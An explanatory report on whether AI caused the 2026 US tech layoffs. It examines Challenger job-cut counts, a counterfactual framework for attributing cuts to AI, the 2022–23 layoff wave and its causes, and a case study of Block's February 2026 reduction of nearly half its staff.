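# Did AI cause the 2026 US tech layoffs, or was it the stated reason?

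## The 2026 job cuts and what it would mean for AI to have caused them

From January through November 2026, US technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts, more than employers in any other industry. Many of the companies gave AI as the reason. Critics replied that these companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, or wanted the money for data centres, and that AI was the more flattering explanation. People on the two sides often agree on the facts of a layoff but disagree about whether AI caused it, because they mean different things by "caused".

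On 26 July, the Financial Times reported that close to 140,000 technology jobs had been cut since January, more than a third of all announced US layoffs. It used company filings and data from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that tracks job cuts. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026), which relayed the story, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft made nearly 50,000 of the cuts, about 6% of their combined corporate staff, in a year when they were spending record sums on AI. Digi.no's *Store jobbkutt i amerikanske tekselskaper til tross for KI-boom* (2026), a Norwegian account of the same story, adds that almost as many tech workers had lost their jobs by late July as in the whole of 2025. The wider labour market was calm, with unemployment at 4.2%. Enrico Moretti, a Berkeley economist quoted in the story, thought that tech executives talk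 about efficiency "rather than admit that they overhired".

The law firm Hall Benefits Law also took up the question in "AI-Related Layoffs: Fact Or Fiction?", an article on Mondaq. It asks whether AI automation drove the layoffs that Cisco, Amazon and Meta announced while reporting record profits, or whether AI was a convenient justification for cost-cutting that frees up capital for technology. In August, The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) called the evidence patchy. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quoted Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, who said of the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

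### How Challenger counts

Most of the numbers in this dispute come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it publishes a tally of the job cuts that US-based employers have announced. Its researchers use public statements and government filings, according to a mid-2025 description in the trade publication HR Dive. The exchange operator CME Group (2026), which summarises the report for traders, also mentions mass-layoff data from state labour departments. The firm sorts the cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gave, and has kept a separate category for AI since 2023.

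An announced job cut is a reduction that an employer says it plans, which doesn't always mean someone loses a job. CME Group warns that the cut may remove a vacant post, happen through attrition (people leave and the company does not replace them), come much later, or never happen. Early-retirement offers can also count as cuts. A company that lets people go in small batches over a year may not appear in the tally at all. The tally also doesn't subtract hiring. In May, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts and 11,250 planned hires.

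The stated reason is whatever explanation the employer gave, and nobody checks it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) sorts the year's cuts into 24 categories, including "Artificial Intelligence", "Closing" and "Avian Flu". The categories add up to the total of 397,755, so each job is counted under only one reason. Employers sometimes give several, as Procter & Gamble did in November when it named AI among the reasons for a large reduction. Someone at Challenger then has to choose a category for the jobs, and the May report gives no rule for choosing. Some of the categories also overlap. Cuts at a company that reorganises its engineering teams around AI tools could be counted under AI, "Restructuring", "Cost-Cutting" or "Technological Update (automation)".

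The "technological update" category matters more than its size in 2026 suggests. In the first half of 2025, HR Dive reported, employers attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology, and only 75 of those to AI by name. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that companies were hiding AI cuts under "technological update" because they "don't want press on it". From January to May 2026, employers attributed 1,353 cuts to technological updates and 87,714 to AI. The AI count alone rose more than a thousandfold. The two categories combined rose to about four and a half times the 2025 figure, which is still a steep increase, but part of the rise in the AI count comes from employers changing the label they use.

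Other trackers reach different totals because they count different things. Layoffs.fyi, a website that follows the tech industry, covers companies worldwide, so it can include the 1,700 jobs that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, said in January it would cut. Those cuts don't clearly belong in a tally of US-based employers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers in every industry each month how many people they actually laid off, but not whether AI was the reason. The total also depends on which companies count as technology. Challenger lists financial-technology companies under a separate heading, FinTech, with 15,034 cuts through November. Including them would raise the year's technology figure from 178,450 to about 193,500.

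The Financial Times figure is very close to the 139,156 technology cuts in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for June. Those cuts are 31% of the report's total of 443,604, which the firm calls nearly a third and the newspaper called "more than a third". The newspaper's use of company filings may explain the difference.

### The figures up to November

Tech job cuts slowed considerably after June. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 178,450 technology cuts from January to November, up 16% from 153,536 in the same months of 2025. Through the end of June, cuts had been up 83% from a year earlier. The five months from July to November added 39,294 cuts, only slightly more than in May alone.

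Across all industries, employers announced 692,510 cuts, 41% fewer than in the first eleven months of 2025. This decline is a poor measure of the change at private companies because the 2025 total included the mass dismissals of federal workers under the Department of Government Efficiency. Excluding government, cuts fell from 320,266 in January to April 2025 to 289,330 in the same months of 2026, according to CME Group.

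Employers attributed 142,393 of the 2026 cuts to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The share in 2025 was 4.5%, according to Zillman's *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'* (2026). Two thirds of the cuts attributed to AI since 2023 came in 2026.

The monthly figures behind that total are very uneven. The table draws on the firm's reports, on CME Group for April and on Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) for March. The rows for January and February, for July, and for August and September come from subtracting one running total from another.

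| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
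| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The number of job cuts attributed to AI fell by a factor of thirty between May and October, then rose back above 20,000 in November. The capabilities of AI systems did not change in that pattern. The count swung similarly in the previous year. Paoli (2025) reported 31,039 AI cuts for October 2025, more than half of that year's AI total of 54,836, while Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 142 for December.

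A count behaves like this when a few very large announcements make up most of it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) counted 153,074 cuts announced that month in nearly 450 separate plans, an average of about 340 jobs per plan. Amazon's announcement of January 2026 covered 16,000. Challenger attributed 12,304 cuts to AI in January and February combined, so it cannot have filed all of Amazon's cut under AI. If it had, that one decision might have more than doubled the AI total for those two months.

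November 2026 is probably another case. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, against 2,304 a year before, and cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 very likely accounts for most of both increases. If Challenger attributed those cuts to AI, as Andy Challenger's remarks about consumer-product makers suggest, then a large part of the November figure consists of jobs that will disappear over four years, and many of those cuts have not happened yet.

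A sharp monthly rise or fall in this series is therefore weak evidence about AI. Three quiet months in the autumn did not show that the AI layoffs were over, nor did May's 40% show that AI caused two in five job cuts.

### How many tech cuts carried another reason

The May report names technology as the main industry citing AI, but doesn't show how many of the 178,450 technology cuts employers attributed to it. The report has one table of cuts by industry and another by reason, but none that combines the two.

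Even if all 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in the country were in technology, at least 36,057 of the 178,450 technology cuts, or 20%, had some other stated reason. This assumes that each job cut has only one stated reason, as the May table implies.

The generous assumption that all AI cuts were in technology is false. In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, but technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts of any kind, so at least 14,043 of that month's AI cuts were in other industries. This raises the minimum number of technology cuts not attributed to AI to 50,100, or 28% of all technology cuts. The firm also wrote that the bulk of FinTech's 5,731 cuts in May cited AI. If "the bulk" means more than half, at least another 2,866 AI cuts were outside technology, and the minimum rises to 52,966, just under 30%.

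At most, then, about 70% of the announced tech cuts were attributed to AI. The real share is probably lower, because the calculation still counts every AI-attributed cut in all the other months as a tech cut. The figures don't set a comparable lower limit, because other industries had enough cuts each month to account for all those attributed to AI.

Even an exact figure would only reflect the reasons employers gave. A company can blame AI for a cut it would have made anyway, or call an AI-driven cut "restructuring" to stay out of the news, so identifying the cause requires a test that doesn't rely on the employer's label.

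### The counterfactual test

Under the natural, counterfactual test, AI caused a job cut if the company would not have made a cut of the same size at the same time without AI. The reason given in the press release doesn't affect the answer.

AI can affect both how many people a company lays off and when. If a company laid off 100 people but would have laid off 60 without AI, then AI caused 40 of the cuts. If it would have laid off the same 100 people a year later without AI, then AI only made the layoffs happen sooner.

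"Without AI" also needs defining, because it could mean without the AI tools the company uses, its managers' beliefs about what those tools will do next year, its spending on AI products, or its rivals' AI products. The same layoff might have happened without one of these but not without another. It therefore helps to distinguish four ways AI might lead to a job cut, plus a fifth case in which the company only cites AI as the explanation.

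An invented company makes them easier to tell apart. Tillbrook sells booking software to hotels and employs 1,000 people, 200 of whom answer customers' questions. In March it announces that it will cut 100 jobs and gives AI as the reason. The announcement is identical in each of the following versions.

In the first version, Tillbrook has used an AI assistant since last summer, and the assistant now resolves half of all customer questions without human help. The company lays off 100 of its 200 support staff. This is *substitution*, which means that AI already does the work the employees did. Without the assistant, Tillbrook would need those employees again. The evidence for substitution would be a record of how much work the assistant handled before the cut and of whether customers accepted the results.

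Now suppose that the assistant is still on trial and settles one question in twenty. The managers have seen a demonstration, expect it to settle half by next year, and cut 100 jobs now. This is *anticipation*. AI passes the counterfactual test, since without it there would have been no forecast and no cut. But the remaining 100 people, not AI, are doing the work of those who left, or customers are waiting longer. Employers may also end up reversing cuts made in anticipation, which does not happen when substitution succeeds. HR Dive cites a Bloomberg report that the payments company Klarna slowed its AI-driven job cuts after concluding that they had gone too far.

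In a third version, Tillbrook has no assistant. It has decided to build an AI product and must rent computing power for $15 million a year. Each job costs it $150,000 a year, so cutting 100 jobs covers the bill. This is *reallocation*, a cut that frees money for AI spending whether or not AI can do any of the work the employees did. Those laid off might be recruiters or office managers. Andy Challenger said in April, in a remark that CME Group reproduces, that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for them was going to AI.

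Reallocation passes the test less clearly than it first seems to. Without AI, Tillbrook might have cut the same 100 jobs to spend $15 million on something else, such as buying a competitor or its own shares. Whether AI made the difference depends on whether the AI project was unusually expensive or urgent. For a company that is always looking for savings, the project may have been neither.

The fourth route is *competitive pressure*. A rival starts selling an AI booking agent at a tenth of Tillbrook's price, hotels switch, Tillbrook's sales fall by 10%, and it cuts 100 jobs to match. Tillbrook may use no AI itself. This route also covers a company whose share price falls because investors expect AI to damage its business. An outsider would see an ordinary cut after a bad year, and Tillbrook could honestly have given "demand downturn" as its reason.

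Finally, suppose that Tillbrook hired 150 people in 2021, when travel was recovering, for growth that never came, and that it was going to cut 100 jobs this spring in any case. The managers cite AI so that the cuts sound like part of a plan rather than an admission that they hired too many people. This is *relabelling*, and Moretti thinks many tech executives are doing it. AI fails the test here because it explains only the wording of the announcement.

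### Several routes at once

Real layoffs rarely have only one of these causes. Suppose that Tillbrook's assistant does the work of 30 support staff, and that the company also needs to cut 100 jobs to cover the $15 million computing bill. It cuts the 30 support staff and 70 other people.

Without the assistant but with the bill, Tillbrook would still need $15 million and would still cut 100 jobs, though different ones. The assistant therefore determined which jobs were cut but had no effect on how many. With the assistant but without the bill, the company would cut 30 jobs, and with neither it would cut none. The question "how many jobs did AI take at Tillbrook?" therefore has three accurate answers, 100, 30 and 0, depending on what it means: AI as a whole caused 100 job losses, AI tools do the work of 30 of the people who left, and those tools added nothing to the total.

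Overhiring complicates the attribution further. If 40 of the 100 jobs would have been cut this year without AI, then AI accounts for 60 of the cuts, though there may be no fact about which 60. The press release overstates AI's role by attributing all 100 cuts to it, but a critic who calls AI only a pretext is also wrong.

Much of the 2026 argument involves claims about different ways AI could lead to layoffs. Magrini's point about workers being replaced en masse concerns substitution, while Andy Challenger's point about the money concerns reallocation, and both can be right about the same layoff. In June, Challenger also described technology companies as "restructuring around it, automating roles, and reallocating budgets". That description covers at least two routes, but his firm counts them all under a single heading in its tables.

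People use the phrase "AI washing" for different things. Forrester, a market research firm, applies it both to companies that use AI to justify layoffs made for other reasons (relabelling) and to companies that cut too early in the hope of AI savings (anticipation), as Zillman explains. Hall Benefits Law discusses it alongside cost-cutting that frees up capital for technology, which sounds like reallocation if the technology is AI. But without AI, the jobs lost to anticipation would still exist, and so usually would those lost to reallocation. Calling AI's role in those cuts a fiction assumes that only substitution counts as causation. The term is more useful if kept for relabelling, where AI made no difference to the cut.

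The stricter view still has some merit. People who ask whether AI caused a layoff usually want to know whether a machine can now do the job, because that tells them whether the job is coming back and whether they should train for it. A cut made to pay for data centres does not answer that question. Railways and telephone networks also took money that might have paid wages, but nobody took that as evidence that they could do the workers' jobs. On this view, reallocation is an investment decision, and AI happens to be the investment. That is a fair reason to report the routes separately, but AI still played a part in what happened to the 100 people at Tillbrook.

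Of the five, relabelling is the hardest to establish from a company's own words, because companies announce relabelled cuts and genuine ones in the same way. Knowing what a company would have done without AI requires a comparison. Chris Martin, a researcher at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Zillman that layoffs at healthy companies may be "a little bit of a hangover effect" from the hiring boom of a few years ago. If he and Moretti are right, tech companies had reasons to cut jobs that predate the AI tools they now cite, and the obvious place to look for those reasons is the wave of layoffs in 2022 and 2023.

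## The tech layoffs of 2022 and 2023, before AI tools were common at work

US technology companies announced 97,171 job cuts in 2022, more than seven times the 12,975 in 2021, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Dec 2022 Challenger Report* (2023). The firm's *December 2023 Challenger Report* (2024) put the 2023 total at 168,032, slightly below the 168,395 in 2001, when the dot-com boom was collapsing. The firm's count for the first eleven months of 2026, 178,450, is only 6% above the 2023 total. Layoffs.fyi counted 165,269 layoffs in 2022, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben, but that figure is not comparable because it is worldwide.

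AI tools could have done very little of the work of the people laid off in that first wave. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after tech companies had announced about 81,000 of that year's job cuts. In 2023, employers in all industries attributed 4,247 cuts to AI. Even if all of them had been at tech companies, they would have made up only 2.5% of the sector's cuts, compared with a maximum of about 70% in 2026.

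Market and economic conditions were the most common stated reason for job cuts across all industries in 2023, cited for 233,448 cuts, or 32%. Tech executives were more specific, and several blamed themselves. Meta cut more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff, in November 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees* (2022) that he had expected the pandemic surge in online commerce to last and had invested accordingly. "I got this wrong," he wrote. Tobi Lütke of Shopify had used the same words in July, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe had given a similar account a week before Meta's, according to The Hustle (2022). When Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, Sundar Pichai told employees that the company had hired for "a different economic reality", Fortune (2023) reported.

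In explaining its layoffs, Meta described AI as something to spend money on. In his message, Zuckerberg listed the company's "AI discovery engine" among the few areas getting more resources. In March 2023, when Meta announced another 10,000 cuts, he called AI its largest single investment (Fortune, 2023). The first wave is therefore a good baseline for layoffs in which AI did not replace workers, but a less clean one for layoffs without a shift in spending toward AI. Even so, in 2022 Zuckerberg expected Meta to spend less on infrastructure, whereas in 2026 it was spending record sums.

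### Pandemic hiring

During the lockdowns people shopped, worked and met online, and tech companies' sales jumped. Managers had to guess whether the jump was permanent. Recruiting takes months, so a company that expected sales to keep growing at the new rate had to hire before the growth came. When shops and offices reopened, demand fell back towards its old trend and the new employees were still on the payroll.

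Meta's costs rose 64% between 2020 and 2022 while its revenue rose 36%, according to a separate Fortune (2023) article, although much of the extra spending went to virtual reality. In September 2022 the company had more than 87,000 employees, about 19,000 (28%) more than a year earlier. The two rounds of layoffs that followed cut about 21,000 jobs, which reversed that year's hiring but not the growth of earlier years.

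Andy Challenger said in January 2023 that companies were correcting the pandemic's "hiring mania". Such a correction should eventually end, because each round of cuts leaves fewer surplus workers. Overhiring could still have caused layoffs in 2026 at companies that had delayed or only half finished the correction, but it explains much less at companies that had already cut deeply.

The surplus may have lasted longer than managers expected because fewer people left. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, told OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, that the lack of hiring was a bigger change in the tech workforce than the layoffs, and that the hiring rate was falling month after month. When few companies are hiring, fewer employees resign, and a company that had counted on resignations to shrink may have to lay people off instead.

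### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023. Higher rates affected tech jobs in several ways. Borrowing became more expensive for the businesses that buy software and advertising, so sales of both slowed. Start-ups found it harder to raise money because investors could now earn a decent return on safe assets. Profits expected far in the future also lost value. A dollar due in ten years is worth about 91 cents today at an interest rate of 1%, but only 61 cents at 5%. Tech share prices depend heavily on distant profits, so shareholders who had rewarded growth began to ask for lower costs. Zuckerberg gave a version of this explanation in March 2023, when he wrote that higher rates make the economy run "leaner" (quoted by Business Insider India).

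Borrowing was still not cheap in 2026. The Fed had lowered its rate to below 4% by the end of 2025, below the peak but far above its 2021 level. Inflation was 3.8% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and that left little room for a return to near-zero rates. In November, employers attributed a third of their job cuts to market and economic conditions, almost the same share as in 2023.

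Companies had had four years to adjust to higher interest rates, so rates can more easily explain why they remained cautious than why tech cuts rose 16% in 2026. Capital wasn't scarce for the largest tech companies either. Amazon, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet were on course to spend well over $800 billion on AI that year, according to PYMNTS. Higher borrowing costs may have made that spending harder to finance, in which case interest rates and AI spending would have caused some cuts together.

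### The tax rule on research and software

A change in US tax law took effect in 2022, the year interest rates began to rise. Section 174 of the tax code covers research spending, including software developers' salaries. Until the end of 2021, a company could deduct this spending from its taxable income in the year it occurred. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen years for work done abroad.

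For example, a start-up with $10 million in sales that spent all of it on American developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule and owed no tax. Under the new rule, it could deduct only half of one fifth of that spending, or $1 million, in the first year, because the law treated the spending as starting halfway through the year. That left a taxable profit of $9 million and, at the federal rate of 21%, a tax bill of $1.89 million, though the company had no money left over. Cutting developers was one way to pay it. If the start-up kept spending at the same rate, deductions from earlier years would add up, bringing the total to $3 million in the second year and $5 million in the third, and the tax bill would fall. The tax bill was therefore highest in the first year, which fits the timing of the first wave of layoffs.

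Nobody has established how many jobs were lost because of it. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) list it as one possible cause of the weakness that began in 2022, but they call this a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

By 2026 the Section 174 rule no longer applied to American developers. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, starting with tax years that began in 2025, and kept the fifteen-year rule for foreign research. It also let companies claim remaining deductions from earlier years faster. The tax code made American developers cheaper to employ in 2026 than it had in 2023, so Section 174 is a poor explanation for new cuts in 2026.

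### Jobs moving abroad

A company can also close a job in Seattle and open a similar one in Bengaluru or Warsaw, where pay is lower. Remote work during the pandemic had shown managers that many teams could function without sharing an office, and some could be spread across countries. Challenger's tally includes the American job cut but not the hire abroad. The company may describe the change in a press release as a gain in efficiency, which is also how companies describe automation.

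Offshoring is a plausible cause of some of the 2026 cuts, but the evidence is thin and the size of its effect is unknown. The pay gap still gave companies a reason to move work abroad, although the tax change of 2025 favoured keeping developers in the United States. *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, announced 12,000 layoffs in 2025 and linked them partly to AI. Those layoffs are hard to reconcile with the idea that American work was simply moving to India, but companies that open their own offices there don't need such contractors. Measuring the effect of offshoring would require each company's headcount by country and occupation before and after its layoffs.

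### AI-exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

If interest rates, overhiring and the tax rule caused the layoffs, the job market should have started to worsen before ChatGPT came out. Frank and colleagues tested this in a paper first posted in January 2026 and revised that October. They used monthly unemployment-insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, in which state agencies list each claimant's broad occupation. For each of 22 occupational groups in each state, they compared the number of claimants with the number of people employed to estimate a worker's risk of being on unemployment benefits.

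They then compared groups by AI exposure. Their score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model, or software built on one, could cut to half the time or less. Construction scored lowest, at 0.07, and computer and mathematical work highest, at 0.74.

Workers in occupations exposed to AI are normally 20% to 80% less likely to claim unemployment benefits. This advantage shrank quickly from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed occupations, the risk of claiming began rising months before ChatGPT's launch and levelled off afterwards. If AI had caused the rise, it should have continued as more people used AI. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, became publicly available in June 2022, but it can hardly explain a similar rise among office staff, architects and lawyers.

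Many researchers have treated ChatGPT's launch as a natural experiment, estimating its effect by comparing workers more and less exposed to AI before and after the launch. Frank and colleagues argue that this comparison is faulty because conditions were already changing for the exposed workers. In their statistical model of unemployment risk, exposed occupations appear to do significantly worse after ChatGPT, but this apparent effect disappears when the model allows those occupations to respond differently to interest rates. In a simpler version of the model, risk in a fully exposed occupation is 66% lower than in an unexposed one at an interest rate of zero, but only 19% lower at 5%.

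Their second objection is that no single date separates the time before AI from the time after it. Language models were improving before ChatGPT and kept improving after it, and employers may base hiring on what they expect AI to do later.

None of this proves that interest rates caused the deterioration. The Fed's rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's launch, so the period of high rates and the period after the launch are almost the same, and the authors acknowledge that their model can barely separate the two effects. This overlap undermines studies that attribute the deterioration to ChatGPT, but it also prevents this study from ruling ChatGPT out.

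One of the paper's tests is weaker than it appears. The researchers used a procedure that searches for dates when the level of unemployment risk shifted, and it identified April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 for all five exposure groups. The procedure required at least twelve months between shifts, and the even spacing suggests that this requirement helped determine the dates. The requirement also meant that the procedure couldn't identify both April and November 2022. The upturn visible in the series themselves is better evidence.

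The paper also follows 10.6 million graduates through their LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were under-represented in the jobs most exposed to AI compared with earlier classes at the same stage, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's launch. They were also under-represented in the best-paid jobs, which suggests that graduate hiring was weak more broadly. A third analysis, of 3 million course syllabi, found that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills had slightly shorter job searches after the launch. This is evidence against AI having made those skills worthless, but the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier and students choose their own courses.

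Tech hiring also began to fall before the new AI tools arrived, according to Brendon Bernard, an economist at the jobs site Indeed, who said the shift towards experienced candidates came later. Tech postings on Indeed in July 2025 were 36% below their level of early 2020, O'Brien reported, and had moved much like postings in the rest of the economy.

The study is less informative about the 2026 layoffs because its unemployment data end before they began, and its authors describe the result as a statement about the past. Unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations also did rise after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington, where Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters. The authors accept that timing alone can't rule out a contribution from AI in those states.

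### Whether 2026 needs AI as an explanation

Tech companies announced 168,032 job cuts in 2023, when AI was doing hardly any of their work, and a similar number in 2026. Ordinary causes were enough to explain the 2023 cuts, so AI isn't needed to explain the scale of the 2026 cuts.

The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 don't show that AI had no effect in 2026, because the causes that were sufficient in 2023 may have faded by then. Congress had reversed the tax rule, interest rates had come down from their peak, and companies had spent years reducing their surplus staff from the pandemic. If these causes fully explained the 2026 layoffs, tech cuts should have declined as the causes faded, but the total was higher in 2026 than in 2025.

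A defender of the argument could reply that layoffs never returned to normal. Simon put them at about 6,000 a month, compared with 2,000 a month from 2015 to 2019, and said they had been elevated since 2022. This looks more like one long adjustment than a new event in 2026. Managers may also have learned from the first wave that investors welcome layoffs, which would give them a lasting reason, unrelated to AI, to keep cutting jobs after the original reasons no longer applied.

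Moretti called blaming layoffs on AI, instead of admitting to overhiring, "an easy way out" for tech executives. Yet in 2022 Zuckerberg, Lütke and Collison had all admitted that they misjudged the pandemic boom. By 2026 such an admission would have been more awkward, because the pandemic was long over and executives would have had to explain why they still had surplus staff. AI was also a more attractive explanation to investors. Moretti may well be right about the motive, but that doesn't show that much of the overhiring remained by 2026.

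Overhiring is also hard to separate from the effects of AI, because whether a company has too many employees depends on the work it needs done. If new tools let 80 people do what 100 did before, the company has 20 more than it needs, even if it needed all 100 when it hired them. Someone who looks only at how fast the company grew in 2021 could mistakenly attribute those 20 to overhiring during the pandemic.

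If leftover pandemic hiring explains the 2026 layoffs, the deepest cuts should be at companies that had not already reversed it. Meta is a poor fit, since it cut about 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023 and was still among the largest cutters in 2026. Amazon is less clear, because the roughly 18,000 jobs it cut in early 2023 were a small part of a much larger workforce. The explanation seems to fit Block better. The payments company hired heavily during the pandemic and cut nearly half its staff in 2026.

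## Block: cutting nearly half the staff and citing AI tools

Block runs Square, which processes card payments for shops and restaurants, and Cash App, which people use to send, spend and borrow money. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He said AI tools had made a smaller company possible. He had also admitted to overhiring, so there is evidence both that AI replaced workers and that Block attributed cuts to AI that it was making for other reasons.

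### Two years of smaller cuts

Block employed about 13,000 people in late 2023, when Dorsey told staff that the company's growth had "far outpaced" its business and revenue growth. Over the following year, he capped headcount, closed Cash App in the United Kingdom and laid off more than 1,000 people in several rounds, Fortune (2024) reported. He also abolished performance improvement plans, which give struggling employees a set period to improve before dismissal. Block cut another 931 jobs in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an entertainment site's summary of Business Insider's reporting. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) dates the restructuring to 2024 and notes that the share price had been lagging.

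In early February 2026, Block began telling hundreds of employees during their annual reviews that they might lose their jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the workforce, or about 1,000 people, was at risk. Hundreds left that month. Briefly's *Inside the Rolling Layoffs at Jack Dorsey's Block*, a digest of a WIRED article, describes remaining staff who were anxious about their performance and had to use generative AI. One of them complained to Dorsey that morale was the worst in four years.

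These were ordinary cuts, tied to performance and cost. Less than three weeks after the reports of a 10% reduction, Dorsey announced a cut of about 40%.

### Dorsey's explanations

In his letter to shareholders, Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building "can do more and do it better". He said the company was not in trouble, and the accounts he published with the letter support him. Gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, up 24% from a year earlier. Gross profit is what remains of revenue after the direct costs of providing the service, but before most salaries. He preferred one large cut because repeated rounds damage morale and trust.

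By Dorsey's own account, the cut was at least partly anticipatory. He expected most companies to make similar changes within a year and wanted to act before Block was forced to, according to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026).

In April he said that Block's leaders had tried the newest AI models over the Christmas holidays and found them much more capable than earlier ones, Fortune (2026) reported. When they returned, they agreed that the company could not stay the same size and worked out how small it could be. Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, had told Fortune (2026) in March that top management had not set a percentage to cut. Managers drew up their own plans, which had to keep the payment systems reliable, meet legal obligations and leave enough people to develop new products. The two accounts are compatible, but neither mentions calculating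 how much work AI was already doing in each team.

By December, Dorsey was putting more emphasis on management structure as a reason for the cuts. The Spanish news site Qué! reported in *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) that he blamed a chain of command that slowed the flow of information and wanted a model with fewer bosses. His February announcement had already mentioned "smaller and flatter teams", and SiliconANGLE (2026) described the cuts at the time as an effort to reduce organisational complexity. Companies removed layers of management long before they had language models, but Dorsey connects the two by arguing that much of a manager's job is passing on information, which software can now do. This is plausible at Block, which works remotely and already records its decisions, designs and code in a form that AI can read. However, Block has not published any measure of how much coordination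 its AI tools have taken over.

### The evidence for substitution

Block had serious AI tools before the layoffs. In early 2024 it began developing Goose, an agent framework, which is software that lets a language model carry out tasks in a company's systems as well as answer questions. A woman who had joined the Goose team only weeks before losing her job told Fortune (2026) that its automations could produce release notes and videos in minutes. She described the decision to cut as a "light switch" and did not single out Dorsey or her managers for blame. Her account shows that the tools saved time on particular tasks, but not that they had replaced her, since her job was building them.

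Block gave its most detailed figures in May, in the shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026). By mid-April, each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to live software as in January. Builderbot, an internal coding agent, was making 15% of those changes, with a person deciding only whether to release each one. Builderbot and other AI tools also reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes.

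The layoffs fell between the two dates, so part of the increase per engineer could come from having fewer engineers. If 100 engineers made 1,000 changes a month in January and Block then dismissed 40 of them, output per engineer would rise by two thirds even if the total stayed at 1,000. At 2.5 times the January output per engineer, the remaining 60 would make 1,500 changes. So if Block cut engineers at about the same rate as other staff, its total number of code changes rose by roughly half.

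That is a large increase, and AI is the most likely explanation for much of it. But the number of code changes is an imperfect measure of work. Engineers using AI may split a job into more, smaller changes, and a company that dismisses its least productive engineers raises its average without any new tools. The comparison also covers a period that began after Block's leaders had started planning the cut, so it is better evidence of what the smaller team achieved by April than of what managers knew in February.

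Software development is only part of what Block does, which leaves a larger gap in the case for substitution. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, wrote that it was unclear which employees would go and where. The few people Block later rehired had worked in engineering, recruiting and creative strategy, among other areas, so the cuts reached well beyond programmers. A coding agent doesn't do a recruiter's job, although a company that has stopped growing needs fewer recruiters. Meanwhile, Block was expanding its field sales team in the United States and abroad.

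Even for software, the 15% figure is well below the two fifths of staff that Block dismissed. The two percentages don't have to match, because AI can also save labour by helping people with the other 85% of changes. But in April, after the cut, people were still writing or directing most of the code.

### The evidence that Block had too many people

Many observers were sceptical from the start. Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) appeared three days after the announcement. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* argued that the real reasons were overhiring and structural problems that predated the enthusiasm for AI. Kowitt's *Jack Dorsey's Mass Job Cuts Expose Tech's Bogus Narrative* (2026) blamed years of absentee leadership, expansion during the pandemic and questionable acquisitions, but accepted that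 AI was a factor.

Block's headcount rose from about 3,900 in 2019 to about 12,500 in 2022. Some of this growth came from acquisitions, including the instalment-payment company Afterpay. Dorsey conceded Block had overhired during the pandemic, but said it had corrected the mistake in 2024. If so, Block had no excess staff from the pandemic left to cut in 2026.

Block's annual figures allow a rough check on that claim. The table shows gross profit per employee for each year, based on year-end headcount.

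| Year | Employees at year end | Gross profit | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,900 | $1.9 billion | $490,000 |
| 2022 | 12,500 | $6.0 billion | $480,000 |
| 2023 | 13,000 | $7.5 billion | $580,000 |
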